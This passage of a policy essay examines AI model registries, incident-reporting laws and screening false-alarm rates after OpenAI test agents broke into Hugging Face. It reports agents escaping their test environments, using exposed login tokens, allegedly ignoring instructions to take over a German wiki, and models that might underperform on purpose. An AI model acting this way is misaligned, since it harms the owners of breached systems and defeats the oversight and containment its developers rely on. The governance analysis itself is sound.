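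There were other cases. Martin had counted four developers whose models got into outside systems that summer. OpenAI has since described two separate incidents in which its models reached the public internet while outside companies were testing them.

### Whether the model was public

OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) shows that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part, was available to selected partners from 26 June. Axios' *GPT-5.6 buzz builds with launch imminent* (2026) gives 9 July as the date of its public launch, two days before the agents broke into Hugging Face. However, the copies under test had weaker safeguards than the ones customers could use.

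The other model caused most of the damage and was never public. OpenAI first called it a "pre-release model", then said a week later that it was a research prototype the company had never intended to release. Only a few staff used it.

A registry that required entries at deployment would have listed GPT-5.6 Sol but not the prototype, and even that entry would have described the product with its safeguards on. A compute trigger that applied from the start of training would probably have recorded both, because OpenAI describes the prototype as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. The change from "pre-release" to "never intended for release" also shows a weakness in any trigger that depends on the developer's plans, since only the developer knows them and it can change them.

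European lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, argues that it probably doesn't, because the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and its duty to report serious incidents covers only models already on the market. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* finds the same gap. Others think the Act can cover models that a company uses only internally. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points to the Act's wording on systems a company puts into service for its "own use", and says the main research exemption covers only systems built and used solely for scientific research. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) also sets out arguments for including internal use. These arguments are stronger for a model that writes a company's software every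 day than for a prototype that a few researchers were testing.

American state laws have a similar gap. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) reviews the "critical safety incidents" that California, New York and Illinois require developers to report. All three states use the same four categories. Three of the categories require actual harm, with bodily injury as the minimum. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a material increase in catastrophic risk. The intrusion may meet parts of that definition, but probably not all of it. Arnold and Llerena object that officials would often need the report to find out whether it was required.

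The Commission has begun to test how far its powers reach. In October the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Constantin (2026), *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. It has asked developers of advanced models, among other things, whether the models run in environments they cannot break out of. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called this the Act's first enforcement test. By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or slip to January, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Stanciuc (2026), *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The argument against the companies may be that they failed to assess risks during internal research, which would avoid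 the question of whether the model was on the market.

A separate inquiry concerns an incident in May, when thousands of OpenAI's agents allegedly ignored instructions and took over a German website. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) reports that OpenAI had filed an incident report by 7 September. The Act requires such reports "without undue delay", but a Commission spokesman would not say when this one had arrived, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

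### Fifty false alarms for four dangerous models

A registry that began at training would have included the prototype, along with many harmless models. Suppose developers register 500 models in a year, five of them dangerous, and officials screen them all using a test with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity. The test flags four of the five dangerous models and about 50 of the 495 harmless ones. Only four of the 54 flagged models, or about 7%, are dangerous.

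That is a good test by the standards of this field, with higher sensitivity and specificity than the British health scanners achieved. But dangerous models are rare, so even a somewhat better test would mostly flag harmless ones. At 95% specificity, it would still raise about 25 false alarms, and one flag in seven would be right.

A cheap second test can help more. Suppose it is just as accurate as the first and its errors are independent, so it is no more likely to flag a harmless model that the first test wrongly flagged than to flag any other harmless model.

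| Rule | Dangerous models flagged (of 5) | Harmless models flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 4 | about 50 | 7% |
| Flag only if both tests are positive | 3.2 | about 5 | 39% |
| Flag if either test is positive | 4.8 | about 94 | 5% |

If officials examine only the models that test positive on both tests, they examine about eight instead of 54. If a full examination takes a team four weeks, this cuts the work from more than four years to about eight months. But they also miss almost two of the five dangerous models instead of one. Officials could avoid most of the additional misses by using the second test only to decide which of the 54 to examine first.

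The assumption that different tests make independent errors is weak. Two hacking benchmarks would probably both miss a model that underperforms on purpose, and neither would detect a danger unrelated to hacking. A second test adds most when it measures something different from the first. For example, after screening a model by computing power, officials could test it on a simulated network or ask how the developer contains its agents.

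Developers have the same problem inside their own companies. Küsters points out that a warning sign that appears across millions of agent runs is useless as an alarm, even if it is obvious to anyone who reads a single run afterwards. If a monitor wrongly flagged one run in 1,000, a company with a million runs a week would have 1,000 false alarms to check each week.

### Remedies

Frequent reviews would help most where capability is growing quickly. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, it grows almost sixfold between annual reviews and about 1.6-fold between quarterly ones. A capability threshold that officials revise once a year will be badly out of date for much of the year. Faster reviews would have done little about sexual deepfakes, because officials had the information for five years without making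 a decision.

**An open category for unlisted dangers** would make developers report anything worrying that the official list leaves out. The best evidence is OpenAI's early warning about emotional reliance, which the EU's four fixed risks still don't cover. With an open category, officials would have received that warning a year before the parents of the 16-year-old sued the company. But OpenAI released its flattering update despite the warning, so developers would also have to state in each entry how they will test for the danger and what result would stop a release. Otherwise, companies would probably fill the category with the same cautious paragraphs every time.

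**Reports of expected capability** would require a developer to state, before training, which tests of dangerous capability it expects the model to pass and how likely that is. Officials could keep the report confidential and compare it with the results. Developers have predicted average performance well and particular abilities badly, so many of these forecasts would be wrong. Officials could still learn from large errors that a company doesn't understand what it is building, and even a wrong forecast would show them what it is trying to build. OpenAI trained its prototype to be persistent and to work with other agents, the two qualities that made the intrusion possible. An official who had read that in the spring would have had a good reason to ask about containment.

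**Registration before internal use** is the only remedy here that would have covered the prototype by name. Fifteen months before the intrusion, Stix and colleagues had already warned in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) that the most advanced systems would first be used inside the companies that built them, and that governance of such use appeared to be absent. New York's RAISE Act goes part of the way by requiring quarterly summaries of internal use and incident reports within 72 hours, but its register lists developers and not their internal systems, as *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* notes.

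Counting internal prototypes would also mean screening more models, which would produce more false alarms. If it raised the number of registered models from 500 to 2,000, and the number of dangerous ones from five to eight, the same screen would produce about 200 false alarms and only 3% of its flags would be right. Grouping prototypes into families, as McKernon and colleagues suggested, would reduce the number of false alarms. So would a narrower trigger, such as any test in which a developer removes safeguards from a model that can hack.

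Reporting after release is the only option for systems like JADEPUFFER, which someone assembles from models that are already available. Such reports come too late to prevent the first harm, but they may prevent the next one. In the weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic and Meta reported that their models had also hacked real systems during tests. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that one company's report led others to check their own records.

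### Two proposals from 2024 and what became of them

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien et al., 2024) proposed an information clearinghouse for AI capabilities that could do both good and harm. The idea came from software security, where people who find a flaw tell those who can fix it before they tell the public. Anyone who found evidence of such a capability would report it to the clearinghouse, either voluntarily or under a legal duty. Its staff would pass the important reports to defenders, to give them as much time as possible to investigate and respond.

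In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) focused more on who should receive safety-critical information. They proposed that developers share it with the government and each other, and that independent experts receive the key parts and advise both the government and developers.

Governments have since adopted much of the proposed reporting but little of the proposed information sharing. California, New York, Illinois and the EU all require some incident reports. Developers also volunteer information. According to Notebookcheck, OpenAI showed the American government what GPT-5.6 could do before its wider release. Anthropic warned defenders through Project Glasswing, but it chose those defenders itself. Arnold and Llerena add that some state laws restrict what officials may share from companies' assessments of internal use, which is nearly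 the opposite of what O'Brien and colleagues wanted.

A report through a clearinghouse in May could have reached Hugging Face more than six weeks before the break-in. OpenAI's later investigation found that agents in unrelated tests that month had already used Hugging Face login tokens that other people had left exposed online. But OpenAI would have had to examine the May activity closely enough to see whose accounts were involved, and it apparently didn't do so until after the damage was done.

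Arnold and Llerena suggest basing reports on whether an event is unexpected, reveals an advanced capability in a dangerous field or shows that security failed, instead of on proof of harm or deception. The escape in May would have met all three conditions. They would allow a brief notice first and a full account later. They prefer reports at regular intervals, so that companies don't rush their assessments before a launch. They also warn that if only a risk assessment triggers a report, companies have a reason to skip the assessment.

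METR has called for independent investigations of the root causes when agents misbehave, according to The Decoder. Küsters compares this with aviation, where independent investigators cover test flights as well as commercial ones. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, assess the agents' behaviour, but it could have refused.

### The case that registries are only paperwork

Some people think a register wouldn't make anyone safer. Governance Intelligence reports that Steven Wolfe-Pereira, who runs a network for AI governance, argued after the intrusion that companies still treat AI as something they can control "with documentation, static settings and occasional reviews". He was writing about company boards, but the objection applies at least as well to a government register. He isn't neutral, because his business depends on demand for better oversight.

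The events support him. OpenAI had far more information than any registry would require, and its staff still let the tests continue. The criminals behind JADEPUFFER would have ignored a register. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion with its own detection system, without being told which model to look out for, as holders of the resilience view would expect. Rules can even hinder defenders. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked its requests because the requests contained real attack code, so the company used an open-weight Chinese model instead. Each false alarm also takes evaluators away from more useful work, and CAISI, the American testing body, has very few to spare.

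But the public knows about the intrusion only because two companies chose to describe it. Hugging Face went to the police without knowing who had attacked it, and OpenAI told it a week after the attack ended. If the developer had been less candid, Hugging Face might never have found out. A duty to report depends less on candour, and it is a light burden compared with requiring approval before release.

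The objection is therefore strong against a register that only collects descriptions of models, but weaker against one that requires somebody to act. On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff had to decide whether to stop a test because agents were moving through the company's network in unexpected ways. An entry in a government database would not have changed their decision. A rule requiring companies to stop a test after any escape from the test environment, and to report the escape to a regulator within 72 hours, might have changed it, and would have applied from late May.
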